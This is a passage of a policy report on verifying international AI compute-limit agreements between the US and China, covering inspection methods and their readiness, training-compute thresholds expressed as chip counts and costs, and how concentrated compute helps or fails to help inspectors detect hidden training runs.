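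If each of the six layers caught only half of all violations and the layers failed independently, together they would miss one violation in 64. In practice, some failures would be connected. For example, a government hiding a training run could choose loyal staff, which would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programs.

| Part of the scheme | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and resident inspectors | Possible now | Access to the site |
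| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Possible now | Loyalty or fear among staff |
| Limits on outside bandwidth | Probably minor changes to existing equipment | Compressed or infrequent exchanges between groups |
| Network monitors | Not ready | Proving what a cluster did from its traffic |
| Sensors and repeated work | Not ready | Trusted data centers and tests for false declarations |
| Records stored on the chip | Not ready | Security against a state, and chips that may need replacing |

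*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of the methods it covers need years of research. One exception is a secure processor attached to each existing chip, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years. Some of the research has begun, including the 2026 experiments with power sensors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

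Better access can make up for some of the missing technology, but the operator then has to reveal more. Inspectors who live at a site and can look at its code need fewer advanced sensors than inspectors who may only read a meter at the gate.

### Limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit on training compute, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose lead author also co-wrote the *Mechanisms* report, sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets it at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷.

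At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, one H100e performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the number of H100e needed to reach that limit in 90 days. The last column applies the same assumptions to a hidden site with 10,000 H100e, roughly the smallest size that outsiders can reliably find.

| Strict limit | H100e needed for 90 days | Rental cost at $1.50 per H100e-hour | Time at a hidden site with 10,000 H100e |
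|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | $0.5 million | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | $5 million | 15 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (for comparison) | 16,000 | $53 million | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | $530 million | 4 years |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. It would mainly affect companies with very large sites, which are the easiest for outsiders to find. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about twice the compute used for Covenant-72B, and a site would need about 160 kilowatts to exceed it in three months. Outsiders cannot find every site of that size, so checking this limit would depend almost entirely on tracking chips.

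The proposals also set lower thresholds above which the work needs a license or monitoring. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* put this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts it at 10²² FLOP and calls for monitoring groups of chips with as little capacity as 16 H100s. At that level, inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

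Like a reporting threshold, a limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a limit that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Inspectors would then face much harder searches than they had prepared for.

### How much concentration helps

One argument that inspection is feasible is that it would involve few parties. The United States and China host more than 80% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between their governments would cover most of it. A few companies own most of the American share and already keep detailed records. Few sites could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors could live permanently at all of them. Even Huawei's campus in Horinger, with about 81,000 H100e, would need about six months.

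The small number of chip makers matters even more, because chips are easier to track from the factory than to find later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends following chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

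But companies concentrate their chips because it is efficient, and a government breaking an agreement would have different priorities. It could spread a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over sites with 10,000 H100e each. Sixteen sites would be enough if splitting the work wasted no compute. If it wasted a third, roughly the loss Epoch AI inferred for eight participants, the government would need about 24. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors may have to monitor even sites with around 5,000 chips.

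Such a plan would need about 240,000 H100e that inspectors didn't know about. This is just over 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, and less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by then. An agreement would therefore have to begin with a trustworthy inventory of existing chips, including illegally obtained ones that their owners have good reason not to declare.

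China's own chip industry also weakens the argument from concentrated supply. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tries to build up its own production (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips made by Huawei, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

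Both governments would also worry about chips with hidden functions. Shavit notes that a chip maker and an operator could secretly agree on built-in software that turns off the records. The United States would have reason to suspect this of Huawei's chips, and China would have reason to fear that monitoring features in Nvidia's chips could spy on users or shut the chips down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that any feature that can enforce rules require approval from several parties before it acts.

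Fear of espionage may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. The sites with the most compute also hold the most valuable models, and a rival could use an inspector, camera or network monitor to help steal them. Shavit suggests removing the storage from selected servers and taking it to a neutral place, so that foreign inspectors never enter the data center. This protects the operator, but it also prevents inspectors from counting the other chips or seeing how they are connected.

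Both governments could still gain from accepting such risks. Shavit suggests that reliable checks on how China uses advanced chips could make some American export controls unnecessary. China would get better chips, and American companies would get more customers. But in November the United States tightened its rules on both exports and remote access.

Because compute is concentrated in a small number of large sites, today's methods are probably enough for useful inspection of a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP, provided both countries open their largest sites and supervise new chips. Inspection would not rule out a violation by a determined government using chips it acquired before the agreement. For a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of large sites hardly matters, because a few hundred untracked chips would be enough to break the limit.
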